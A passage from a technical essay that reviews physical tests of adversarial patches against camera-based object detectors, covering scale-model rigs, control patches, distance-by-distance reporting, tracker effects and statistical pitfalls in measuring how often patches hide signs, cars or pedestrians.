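pixels. Dividing both distances by ten makes the blur ten times larger. With a 3 mm opening and the focus at 20 metres, a full-size sign 5 metres away blurs by 0.45 pixels. On the one-tenth rig, with the focus at 2 metres and the sign at half a metre, the blur is 4.5 pixels, enough to wipe out fine detail in a patch. Narrowing the opening to a tenth would fix the focus, but it would let in only a hundredth of the light, and at such small openings the light spreads out and blurs the image anyway.

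Sensor noise depends on how much light each pixel collects. Moving closer to a smaller sign doesn't change this amount, because a surface looks equally bright from any distance, but moving indoors reduces it. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux for their outdoor tests of production cars, described below (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). A well-lit office has about 500 lux. With fifty times less light and the same camera settings, the random noise from the light itself is about seven times larger relative to the signal. Raising the camera's gain brightens the picture but amplifies this noise equally.

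Surfaces and lighting also differ between a model and a real road. A printer's dots and the grain of the paper stay the same size on a smaller print, so the model sign shows less detail. Ordinary paper lacks the coating that many real road signs have to send headlamp light back towards the car. The Sun lights all parts of a sign almost equally, whereas a lamp one metre from a model lights the near edge more strongly than the far one. Clouds, low sun and reflections from wet roads are hard to reproduce at any size.

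Scaling also changes how the vehicle moves. If a one-tenth scale model keeps the original timing, braking at 5 m/s² becomes braking at 0.5 m/s², but gravity stays at 9.8 m/s². How far a car's nose dips under braking depends on the ratio of its deceleration to gravity, so an exact miniature would dip far too little. A smooth rail leaves out both this dip and the vibration of the road unless the tester adds them.

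Some of these differences favour the attack and others favour the detector. Poor focus and noise tend to destroy a patch's detail, so a small rig may understate the patch's effect. Uniform lighting and a steady camera tend to preserve that detail, so the rig may also overstate the effect. Experiments are needed to find out which influence is stronger, because it can't be calculated from geometry.

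The best-controlled experiment would print one attack at two sizes, make both appear the same size in pixels, and compare each with a clean target. None of the studies below does exactly this. One tests related versions of a camouflage pattern on model cars and a real car. The rest report numbers at a single size, so we can only infer whether their results hold at other sizes.

### Toy cars and a model self-driving car

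In a 2022 preprint, *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues tested a patch meant to make YOLO label a car as a bus. They optimised it on surveillance video of real traffic, using software to place it on the cars' bonnets. For the physical test, they printed it on paper, fixed it to the bonnets of two toy cars, one red and one white, and drove each towards a camera by remote control. Each video lasted three to four seconds and had about 80 frames.

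The detector labelled the patched toy cars as buses in 95.9% of detections, compared with 3.7% for a patch of random colours of the same size and shape. In 7.5% of cases it reported both a car and a bus. The random-patch control shows that covering the bonnet with busy colours was not enough to produce the higher rate.

The digital success rate on comparable video was 94.6%, slightly lower than on the toys. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is because software sometimes misplaces the patch, whereas a real one is always in the right place on the car. But the tests differed in more than size, since the full-size cars had digital patches and the toys had printed ones. A loss from printing could therefore have cancelled a gain from simpler surroundings.

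The paper gives no speed, distance or scale factor for the toys, so readers cannot use the pinhole formulas to work out what road situation the videos represent. The frames also come from a few short runs, and neighbouring frames look similar, so 80 frames carry far less information than 80 separate tests. Shapira and colleagues link to a video of the attack on a real car but report no success rate for it.

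The other toy-car tests show how much placement matters. On the boot, with the car driving away, the patch succeeded in 83% of detections. On the door it succeeded in 94.2%, but the detector also drew a "car" box in a third of cases. Squeezing the patch into a narrow rectangle cut its success on the bonnet to 72.6%. Changing a patch's proportions to fit a model car can therefore alter the result even when distance and speed stay the same.

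*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, gives the distances that the toy-car study lacks. The researchers used a printed stop sign and a Quanser QCar, a one-tenth-scale research car with its own camera and computer, and kept both stationary. For each combination of patch, size, position and distance, they ran the detector for 15 seconds and recorded its confidence for the label "stop sign". The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 metres, which correspond to 3 to 9 metres on a road if the sign was also one-tenth size.

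The team compared three patches, optimised to look like natural images, with plain white and black squares of the same sizes. At 0.30 metres, the clean sign scored 0.78. The large optimised patches lowered this by 0.32 to 0.36, but a white square lowered it by 0.27 and a black one by 0.23, so most of the drop came from covering part of the sign. The small patches give clearer evidence that the pattern matters, because the optimised ones lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.22 while the plain squares had almost no effect.

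Most effects were modest from 0.45 metres onwards. At 0.60 metres, the large black square had a larger effect than any of the large optimised patches, and at 0.90 metres all the optimised patches changed the score by 0.02 or less. The weaker effects at longer distances fit the pinhole formula, in which tripling the distance reduces a patch's area in pixels to one-ninth.

A lower score doesn't necessarily stop the detector from finding the sign. Even the largest average drop in the study leaves a score of about 0.42, well above 0.25, a common default threshold for YOLO detectors. The clean sign's score also varied with distance, from 0.71 at 0.38 metres to 0.90 at 0.90 metres, so a tester who measured it at only one distance could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the patch. D'Urso and colleagues' results so far cover size and distance but not speed, and they plan to test the attack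 while the car drives and brakes.

Both studies used detectors that could recognise the models, but a detector may fail to do so if the models appear at a different size from the objects in its training images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches failed completely against detectors trained on overhead images, whatever the print size or paper. In a close-up, one detector labelled a Jeep as a building, probably because it had learned from satellite images in which vehicles are tiny. The researchers suggest that differences in scale and lighting may also explain why the patches failed. The target should therefore span as many pixels in a small rig as it would in real use, even if a closer view looks clearer to a person.

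### Camouflage on model cars and a real one

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test at two sizes in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, which has not been peer-reviewed. They covered a Peugeot 307 saloon in printed film, leaving only parts such as the windows, wheels and lights exposed, and used a matt finish to avoid bright reflections. They compared the result with digital tests and tests on 1:24 models.

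The researchers parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, and photographed it while stationary from all round at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They took 394 photographs, some with the camouflage and some without. The table gives each detector's miss rate, the percentage of cars it failed to find, first for the clean car and then for the camouflaged one. The RT-DETR detector has a different internal design from the YOLO models.

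| Detector | Digital test | 1:24 model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 → 59.5 | 31.6 → 19.8 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 4.7 → 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 → 63.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

The camouflage worked far less well on the real car than in the digital test. Results on the scale models did not reliably predict those on the real car, and the direction of the error varied by detector. For RT-DETR, the camouflage raised the miss rate by 30 percentage points on the scale models and 2.5 on the real car. For YOLOv8, the increases were similar, at 8 and 6 points. For YOLOv5, the camouflage lowered the miss rate by 12 points on the scale models but raised it by 13 on the real car.

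Di and colleagues describe the attack as weakening progressively from digital test to model to real car. YOLOv5's precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, fits this description, but its miss rates don't. Precision fell from 97% to 45% on the models and from 99% to 93% on the real car. The camouflage on the models mostly made YOLOv5 draw wrong boxes. Whether the small test overstated or understated the attack depends on whether a tester uses precision or miss rate.

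Even without camouflage, the detectors missed about a third of the models but almost none of the real cars. This suggests that the models were harder to recognise, either in themselves or because of how the researchers photographed them. An attack may change an uncertain detection more easily than a confident one.

Other things changed besides size. The researchers had designed the pattern for a car of a different shape, so they cut, stretched and rejoined it to fit the Peugeot, then used software to add detail for printing at full size. Each step may have weakened the pattern. The photographs of the real car with and without camouflage were also taken about a week apart, because the film took time to make and fit, so light and camera positions differed between the two sets.

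Changing the car can greatly affect a patch's success rate, even at full size. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes patches optimised on images of a Hyundai Elantra. They succeeded 71% of the time on a Fiat Tipo, which looked similar, and 51% on a Toyota Corolla of another colour. This 20-point difference between two real cars is larger than some of the differences in the table, so a gap between a toy car and a different real car is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

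Di and colleagues also photographed the camouflaged Peugeot in the evening. YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the cars, down from 17.0% in daylight, and the researchers conclude that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail from the camera. This is plausible, but they report no evening results for a clean car. In the evening, two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, missed 0.5% and 0% of camouflaged cars, whereas in daylight they missed 13.6% and 14.1% of clean cars. Hiding the pattern can't make a car easier to detect than a clean one, so the evening photographs were probably easier for some other reason, such as distance or viewpoint.

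### A full-size approach at walking pace

None of the tests at known distances involved motion. In the preprint *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a phone inside a moving car to film a standing pedestrian with an A4 sheet on the chest. The phone recorded 30 frames per second as the car drove at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away until it reached the pedestrian. When the sheet was blank, the detector found the pedestrian reliably and with confidence above 0.9.

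Cao and colleagues measured the longest unbroken stretch of video in which the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the pedestrian completely. For their own patch, this was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, in roughly the last 4 metres. For three patches from earlier work, it was 12, 9 and 5 frames. All the patches went through the same procedure, so the difference is probably due at least partly to their patterns, although the researchers acknowledge that they could not keep the light, background and relative positions exactly constant between runs.

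The distance is again consistent with the pinhole formula. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an A4 sheet appears about 10 pixels wide at 20 metres and 50 at 4 metres. The duration is harder to transfer to other speeds. A car at 7 km/h covers about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds. If the patch works over the same stretch of road at 50 km/h, the gap in detections shrinks to about a third of a second, or 10 frames, which a tracker might bridge.

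Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they think successful attacks from farther away are unlikely to create serious danger. That may hold at walking pace, since a car braking at 5 m/s² from 7 km/h stops within about 40 cm. From 50 km/h it needs 19 metres, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. At that speed, failing to detect the pedestrian only in the last 4 metres would hardly matter if the car had already begun to brake. The frames from beyond 20 metres would matter most.

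### Production cars

A test on a production car covers the whole system, from the lens to the warning on the display. Early results favored attackers. *DARTS* (2018) describes drive-by tests of printed signs, with three runs for each attack, in which some attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Those tests used the researchers' own classifier. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman applied the method to a production car. They reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car's sign recognition in real driving, and claimed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of its kind.

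One car is a small sample, and much has changed since 2019. For a peer-reviewed study presented at the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they listed five possible models (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they had used. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs; one recognised both.

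The researchers drove on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign, at the site's limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The cars' software is secret, so they optimised each attack against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would also work on the cars. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

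The cars displayed every unaltered sign in all three runs. Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for the attacks against detectors not used to design them. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the gap, because the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors that were used to design them.

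The cars also ran unknown software, so these results don't isolate the effect of real vehicles. But Wang and colleagues found that some of this software stores the signs it detects, which makes speed important. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it.

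They model this by dividing the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect a clean sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise the sign, there are $d/vt$ segments. If the attack hides the sign in each segment with the same probability $p$, and the segments are independent, the chance of hiding it throughout is

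$$p^{\,d/vt}.$$

Suppose that the car can detect the sign from 40 metres, needs one second to memorise it, and that $p$ is 0.9. At 5 mph there are about 18 segments, and the attack succeeds 15% of the time. At 30 mph there are only three, and it succeeds 73% of the time. The patch, car and sign are the same, but the faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign. Neighbouring segments resemble each other, so the real difference is probably smaller.

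The two successful attacks in the car-park tests hid the sign throughout a long, slow approach, so on this model they should do at least as well at road speed. The 28 failures are less conclusive, because some of those attacks may have hidden the sign for most of the approach and failed only because it was detected during a single second, which a shorter approach at 30 mph might not have included.

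Wang and colleagues estimated results at 25 to 35 mph without driving the cars any faster, using a more detailed version of the formula with a separate success rate for each 5 metres of distance. They measured the printed attacks outdoors against the public detectors they were originally designed to fool. The rebuilt version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. With memory included, its estimated success rate was 6.6%. The success rate of the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. Both estimates assume that the patch works as well on each frame at 35 mph as it did during the measurements. Checking that would require a test track or a scaled rig fast enough to reproduce the blur.

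## What must be held fixed, varied and measured for a fair test?

A rig that repeats a path exactly makes a fair comparison possible, but the tester still has to decide what to compare the patch with, keep everything else constant and define a miss. Brett Jefferson and Carlos Ortiz Marrero worked on these problems in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, using a green vase as the target. Their camera sat on a rail but never moved, so the test was static. They published the counts for every condition, so readers can check what each control contributed.

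### One vase in twenty conditions

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero fixed a sheet of Plexiglas 5 inches (13 cm) in front of the camera and attached 2-inch (5 cm) square patches to it one at a time. A vase stood 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind the sheet, either directly behind the patch or slightly to one side of it, under a halogen or LED bulb. In each of these 20 conditions, they recorded 500 frames and counted how often the detector YOLOv2 found a vase.

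The test used three optimised patches. "Composite" and "ImageNet CxO" were meant to lower the product of two scores: the score for the class "vase" and *objectness*, the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. "ImageNet O" was meant to lower objectness alone. For comparison, the vase was filmed with no patch and with a plain white paper square of the same size.

The researchers kept the camera's white balance, exposure and focus fixed. On automatic settings, a camera may darken the whole picture when a white square appears, making the vase easier or harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the patch's pattern. They also let each bulb warm up for 30 seconds and left each patch untouched while they changed bulbs.

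Their score for a patch $P$ over a set of conditions $E$ is

$$S(P,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{f_{\varnothing,e}-f_{P,e}}{n}$$

where $f_{\varnothing,e}$ is the number of detections in condition $e$ without a patch, $f_{P,e}$ is the number with the patch, and $n$ is the number of frames, here 500. A patch scores 1 if the detector finds the bare vase in every frame and the patched one in none. A negative score means that the patch helped the detector. The table works this out for the Composite patch under the LED bulb.

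| Distance behind sheet | Detections, no patch | Vase centred behind patch | Score | Vase to one side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 0 | 419 | −0.838 | 2 | −0.004 |
| 5 inches | 500 | 500 | 0 | 247 | 0.506 |
| 10 inches | 500 | 27 | 0.946 | 500 | 0 |
| 15 inches | 500 | 0 | 1 | 479 | 0.042 |
| 20 inches | 500 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At 10 inches, a small sideways shift made a nearly perfect attack useless. At 1 inch, the detector never found the bare vase but often found it when the patch covered part of it. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that YOLOv2 performs poorly on very large objects, and that covering part of the vase somehow gave the detector enough context.

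The Composite patch had the highest average score of the three, 0.536 over all 20 conditions, but its individual scores ranged from −0.838 to 1, so a test with one bulb and one distance could have produced almost any result. It scored 0.707 under the halogen bulb and 0.365 under the LED, although the researchers had expected the brighter LED to favour the patches. Even without a patch, the detector was less reliable under the halogen bulb, finding the vase in only 298 of 500 frames at 15 inches.

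### Did the pattern hide the vase, or did the paper?

The white square scored 0.241, nearly half the Composite patch's score. ImageNet CxO scored 0.424 and ImageNet O scored 0.135. Because ImageNet O scored lower than the white square, there is no sign that its pattern added anything to the effect of covering part of the vase. Without the white square for comparison, ImageNet O would have looked like a weak but working attack.

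Occlusion was especially important in this experiment because the patch stayed 5 inches from the camera while the vase moved back. The patch blocked an area 2.4 inches across at the vase's distance when the vase was 1 inch behind the sheet, and 10 inches across when it was 20 inches behind. At 20 inches, the detector found the vase only 120 times in 2,000 frames with the white square. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge that occlusion may explain the results at the longer distances and call for further tests.

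A patch on a stop sign shrinks in the image along with the sign and always covers the same share of it. On a moving rig, the patch should therefore be attached to the target, unless the attack being tested sits on the lens or windscreen.

A white square tests for occlusion but not for distraction by a busy texture. A patch of random pixels, like the one Shapira and colleagues put on their toy cars, tests for both. A tester could also cut the optimised patch into blocks and shuffle them, which keeps its colours but breaks up its pattern.

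The off-centre results in the vase experiment have another weakness. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed the no-patch condition only with the vase in the centre, then reused those counts as the baseline for the ten off-centre conditions. They describe the shift sometimes as a movement of the vase and sometimes as a movement of the patch. The baseline is correct if only the patch moved, but if the vase moved, the detector might have found it more or less often in its new position even without a patch. Either way, the ranking is the same in the ten centred conditions alone, where Composite scores 0.582, ImageNet CxO 0.507, the white square 0.285 and ImageNet O 0.158.

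Comparing an attack with a baseline measured on different images can distort the result, as a digital benchmark illustrates. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) moved patches from the top left of the image to the bottom right. Because they wanted no patch to overlap a person, the move changed which test images they could use, so they measured the detector without a patch again. Its average precision, which summarises how completely and correctly it finds objects, was 76.13% on the first set of images and 80.01% on the second. One attack in the new position left it at 75.87%, a loss of 4.1 percentage points that would appear to be only 0.3 against the old baseline.

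### What does a screen control, and what does it change?

Displaying the patches on a screen keeps them all in the same position, as in the test with celebrity cut-outs in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues also controlled the lighting, and their six cut-outs kept the subject's pose and clothing constant, which a volunteer can't do exactly.

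In one study, filming distances ranged from 2 to 9 metres, with angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. Each patch's score was the average of the detector's highest detection score in each frame. The controls were a black screen and a screen of random noise. The black screen covers as much of the scene as a patch does, so comparing a patch with it removes the effect of occlusion.

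As the camera moved away, the cut-outs became harder to detect even with the controls on the screen, and the optimised patches generally lost some of their effect. The team's patches, made of larger blocks of uniform colour, worked better than an earlier design at most distances and angles, but at some distances a patch's effect departed sharply from the trend. Steeper viewing angles weakened the patches only roughly as the team had expected, and some patches still worked at extreme angles.

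Bagley and colleagues suggest that losses during imaging and the light in the room contributed to these spikes. Changes in pose or printing can't be the cause, because the screen and cut-outs kept both constant. A moving rig could be used to test this further by taking frames every few centimetres and repeating the pass. A spike at the same distance in every pass would suggest that something about that view of the patch caused it, while a spike in only some passes would suggest noise.

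A flat cut-out seen from 45 degrees appears only 71% as wide as it does from the front, whereas a real person hardly narrows, so the results at steep angles apply better to flat objects such as signs than to people. The researchers also tried their patches in physical tests on detectors they had not used to design them, but left out the results as "not good enough to be reported". Readers need the failures as well as the successes to judge how often the attack works.

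A screen also changes the attack. Because they didn't print their patch, Bagley and colleagues dropped the part of the optimisation that normally keeps a patch's colours printable. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues did the same in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, where they attached television-sized screens to a car and filmed it with a phone from 4 metres away. Both groups measured success rates on screens, and a printed copy might do worse.

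Sunlight affects screens and prints differently. In an underground car park, Hoory and colleagues' best patches hid the car in 80% of frames as the camera moved through a quarter-circle around it, but outdoors at noon on a sunny day they hid it in only 23.2%. Hoory and colleagues attribute the drop to the general brightness and to reflections from the screens. A printed patch reflects sunlight and so brightens along with its surroundings, while the light a screen gives out stays the same. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how a printed patch would perform in the sun. Part of it may also have occurred because the car was easier to detect outdoors, which can't be ruled out because Hoory and colleagues give no figures for blank screens in either place.

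Screens may also change colour when the camera views them from the side, and some flicker too fast for people to notice but slowly enough to leave bands in a short exposure. It may be most practical to compare many patches on a screen, then print the important ones and their controls and repeat part of the test. Changing the camera is also a useful check. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) ran its experiments indoors under an adjustable lamp and repeated the brightness and hue tests with a second camera in case the first had produced the result.

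### Which detections count?

With the vase 1 inch behind the ImageNet CxO patch under the LED bulb, YOLOv2 made 955 detections in 500 frames because it drew separate boxes around the top and bottom of the vase in nearly every frame. It never detected the bare vase in this condition, so the score is (0 − 955) ÷ 500 = −1.91, although the difference between two detection rates can't be lower than −1. Counting at most one detection per frame would raise the patch's overall score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

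An attack can also look better than it is when the detector splits one object into several boxes. Many tests accept a detection only if its *intersection over union* with the object's true outline is at least 0.5. This is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a patch causes the detector to draw two small boxes on a pedestrian, both may fall below 0.5, and the frame counts as a successful attack. But a car would probably still brake if it detected only part of a pedestrian. Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no box overlaps that person at all. They count an image as a success if anyone in it is hidden. This makes success easier in a crowd, but it doesn't matter on a rig with a single target.

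Which wrong labels count as a success also matters. Hoory and colleagues counted a frame as a success if the detector labelled the car a bus, even though a self-driving car would respond to both in much the same way. When they stopped counting "bus" and "truck" and optimised new patches for this stricter test, the best success rate was 72%. An attack can also succeed only partly. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the detector sometimes labelled a toy car as both a car and a bus. Stretching the patch left its success rate almost unchanged at 93.6%, but raised the share of these double labels from 7.5% to 21.8%.

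Average confidence can be misleading if it includes only successful detections. With the Composite patch at 5 inches, the vase to one side and the LED on, YOLOv2 detected the vase 247 times with an average confidence of 0.928. Without the patch, it detected the vase 500 times with the same average confidence. The average excludes the frames in which the patch worked. To avoid this, the computer should save the highest score for the target in every frame, including scores below the detection threshold.

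Some researchers compare a patch with its baseline by division instead of subtraction. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* defines the *objectness score ratio* as the target's average objectness in video with the patch divided by its average in video of the same scene without it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 for a printed patch on a car's roof, so the average score fell by about 66% to 80%.

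When the baseline is weak, a ratio of detections shows a patch's effect better than a difference does. At 1 inch under the halogen bulb, with the vase centred, the Composite patch cut detections from 182 to 7, a drop of 96%, but its difference score is only 0.35. Under the LED bulb at the same distance, the baseline is zero, so a ratio can't be calculated. Publishing the raw counts with and without the patch lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

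### Why results need to be reported by distance

A single success rate for a whole approach depends heavily on the distance at which the approach begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed full-size printed stop signs beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this distance into nine ranges and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames. The table shows the percentage of frames in which two detectors found the sign, first when it was clean and then when it was altered. The attack on YOLOv2 uses Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and the attack on YOLOv5 is a later one.

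| Distance | YOLOv2, clean → altered | YOLOv5, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 → 58.2 | 100 → 91.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 → 90.0 | 100 → 100 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 → 76.2 | 100 → 100 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 → 34.6 | 100 → 99.7 |
| 20–25 m | 0 → 0.1 | 98.7 → 88.2 |
| 25–30 m | 0 → 0 | 89.4 → 48.4 |
| 30–35 m | 0 → 0 | 52.3 → 3.9 |
| 35–40 m | 0 → 0 | 25.3 → 0 |
| 40–45 m | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Averaged over the nine ranges, the attack on YOLOv2 succeeded 71.2% of the time and the attack on YOLOv5 41.0%. But over the same ranges, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time and YOLOv5 missed it 26.0% of the time. The attack on YOLOv2 therefore added about 5 percentage points of misses and the attack on YOLOv5 about 15, which reverses their ranking by success rate.

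Even these corrected averages don't show at what distances the attacks worked. The stickers affected YOLOv2 most clearly in the last metre before the sign left the picture. The detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one between 10 and 20 metres. The attack on YOLOv5 was most effective between 25 and 40 metres, where the clean sign was already becoming hard to detect. Extending the test to 90 metres would have raised both success rates without changing the signs.

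### A plan for a moving rig

*AdvScene* (2026) points out, in discussing image benchmarks, that fixed photographs don't let a tester vary the camera's path past a particular patch. A tester can do this with a rail, which also covers every distance in a single run, leaving more time for controls and repetition.

In a test on a stop sign, for example, the tester makes one run each with a clean sign, a plain square, a random-pixel patch and the attack. These four runs form a block, and a computer randomises the order within each block. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero always filmed the no-patch condition first, so any slow change in a lamp or camera would have affected the patches differently from the baseline. With a random order, such changes add some noise but don't consistently favour one condition. Lighting and speed stay the same within a block and change between blocks.

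With the hardware trigger described earlier, each attacked frame has a matching frame from the plain-square run. The detector may find the sign in both frames of a pair, in neither, only with the plain square, or only with the attack. The attack's net effect is the number of pairs in which the detector finds the sign only with the plain square, minus the number in which it finds the sign only with the attack. Publishing both numbers also reveals cases in which the attack helped the detector.

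The tester should then plot the results by distance and record the longest unbroken run of misses, as Cao and colleagues did with their pedestrian. An invented example shows why. A car approaches a stop sign at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a camera that takes 10 frames per second, so it moves 1.5 metres between frames. The first of 24 frames is 50 metres from the sign. The tracker starts following the sign after three consecutive detections and drops it after five consecutive misses, one of the settings Wang, Luo and colleagues tested. The car brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop, and it starts braking at that distance if it is tracking the sign.

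Patch A causes three misses after every three detections. Patch B causes no misses for six frames, then twelve in a row, then none for the last six. Patch C also causes twelve misses in a row, but they start three frames earlier than B's.

| Invented patch | Frames missed | Longest run of misses | Tracker drops the sign at | Tracker finds it again at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 24 | 3 | never | – |
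| B | 12 of 24 | 12 | 35 m | 20 m |
| C | 12 of 24 | 12 | 39.5 m | 24.5 m |

All three patches have a success rate of 50%. With patch A, the tracker never loses the sign, and the car stops normally. With patch B, the car has no sign to brake for until it is 20 metres away, so it passes the sign at 5 m/s (18 km/h). With patch C, the tracker recovers the sign just in time for the car to stop. The length of the longest run of misses is enough to distinguish A from B, but distinguishing B from C requires the position of that run.

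The result also depends on the tracker. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a setting that needs four detections in a row to start following a sign and 40 misses in a row to drop it. With that setting, the car would stop in time despite patches B and C. Patch A never allows more than three detections in a row, so the tracker would never start following the sign and the car would drive past without braking. If testers publish the result and position for every frame, others can repeat the calculation for their own tracker.

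A detection rate alone doesn't show whether misses occur in consecutive frames. When Wang, Luo and colleagues transferred their road measurements to a simulator, they dropped detections at random to match the rate measured at each range. If each frame independently has a 50% chance of a miss, the chance that any given five frames are all misses is 1 in 32. Misses on a real camera tend to cluster because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so random dropping probably makes long gaps too rare.

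### How many results do 500 frames give?

When nothing in the scene moves, the detector's output usually stays the same from frame to frame, so 500 frames are hardly more informative than a few. In the vase experiment, 53 of the 80 counts with a patch were exactly 0 or 500. The experiment produced 10,000 frames for each patch but at most 20 separate results.

If those 20 conditions are treated as independent, the Composite patch's score of 0.536 has a standard error of about 0.11, and a true average of zero would be very unlikely. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's analysis gave weaker evidence. When they compared the two vase positions, the 68% confidence intervals for Composite and ImageNet CxO excluded zero, but these intervals are narrower than the usual 95% ones. In an analysis of variance, no patch's score differed significantly from zero.

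Pseudo-replication means counting related measurements as independent ones. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026) warns that pooling frames from different videos does this and makes results look more certain than they are. Motion only partly reduces the problem. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026) found that image-quality measurements stayed related over about 6 frames in one video and about 47 in another. At those rates, a 150-frame run contains the equivalent of about 25 independent measurements in the first case and 3 in the second. The figure for a rig will depend on its speed and frame rate.

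The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per run, such as the share of frames missed or the longest gap, and base the uncertainty on how much it varies between runs. For the plan above, the tester subtracts the plain-square result from the attack result in each block, then estimates the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. The computer draws recorded blocks at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test, and averages their differences. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the confidence interval. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) resamples whole videos in the same way, keeping all the trials from one video together.

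A bootstrap is unreliable with only a handful of blocks. With very few, the tester can instead count the blocks in which the attack caused more misses than the plain square. If the pattern makes no difference and the order was random, each is equally likely to cause more misses in any block. The same one would cause more misses in all of five blocks by chance one time in 16, and in all of six one time in 32, so this method needs at least six blocks to meet the usual 5% standard.

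The choice of what to count as one independent sample can change a study's conclusion. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a car detector that uses laser scans still met limits on false detections when conditions changed, such as from clear weather to rain. They found several clear failures when they counted each frame as independent, but those failures were no longer conclusive when they counted each continuous recording instead. Counted that way, neither of their two large datasets contained enough recordings to show that the detector met any of the limits.

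If a failure occurs in a share $\alpha$ of runs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs without a failure, since 29 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n$ is at most 0.05. At one minute per run, a motorised rail could complete these runs in about half an hour. But the runs would all use the same print, camera and lamps, so the claim would hold only for that set-up. A claim about printed copies in general would need 29 different prints, and a claim about outdoor light would need recordings from many days.

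## What do camera tests show that digital tests miss?

A rig's results depend on its print, camera and lamps, all of which a digital test leaves out or imitates in software.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues measured how much digital and camera test results can differ. They used two published attacks to optimise patches for five objects, including a stop sign and a cup. After testing each patch digitally, they printed it on a professional press, attached it to the object and photographed it from half a metre away. The table shows each detector's average confidence in the correct label.

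| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Once printed, the patches had only about a fifth to a quarter of their digital effect. For YOLOv3, nearly all of the remaining effect came from the cup, whose score fell from 0.97 to 0.58. A potted plant's score was slightly higher with the printed patch than without it.

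This comparison shows the size of the gap but not its cause, because printing, lighting and photography all changed the patch at once. To isolate a cause, an experimenter has to change one step and keep the others fixed.

### Colour lost in printing

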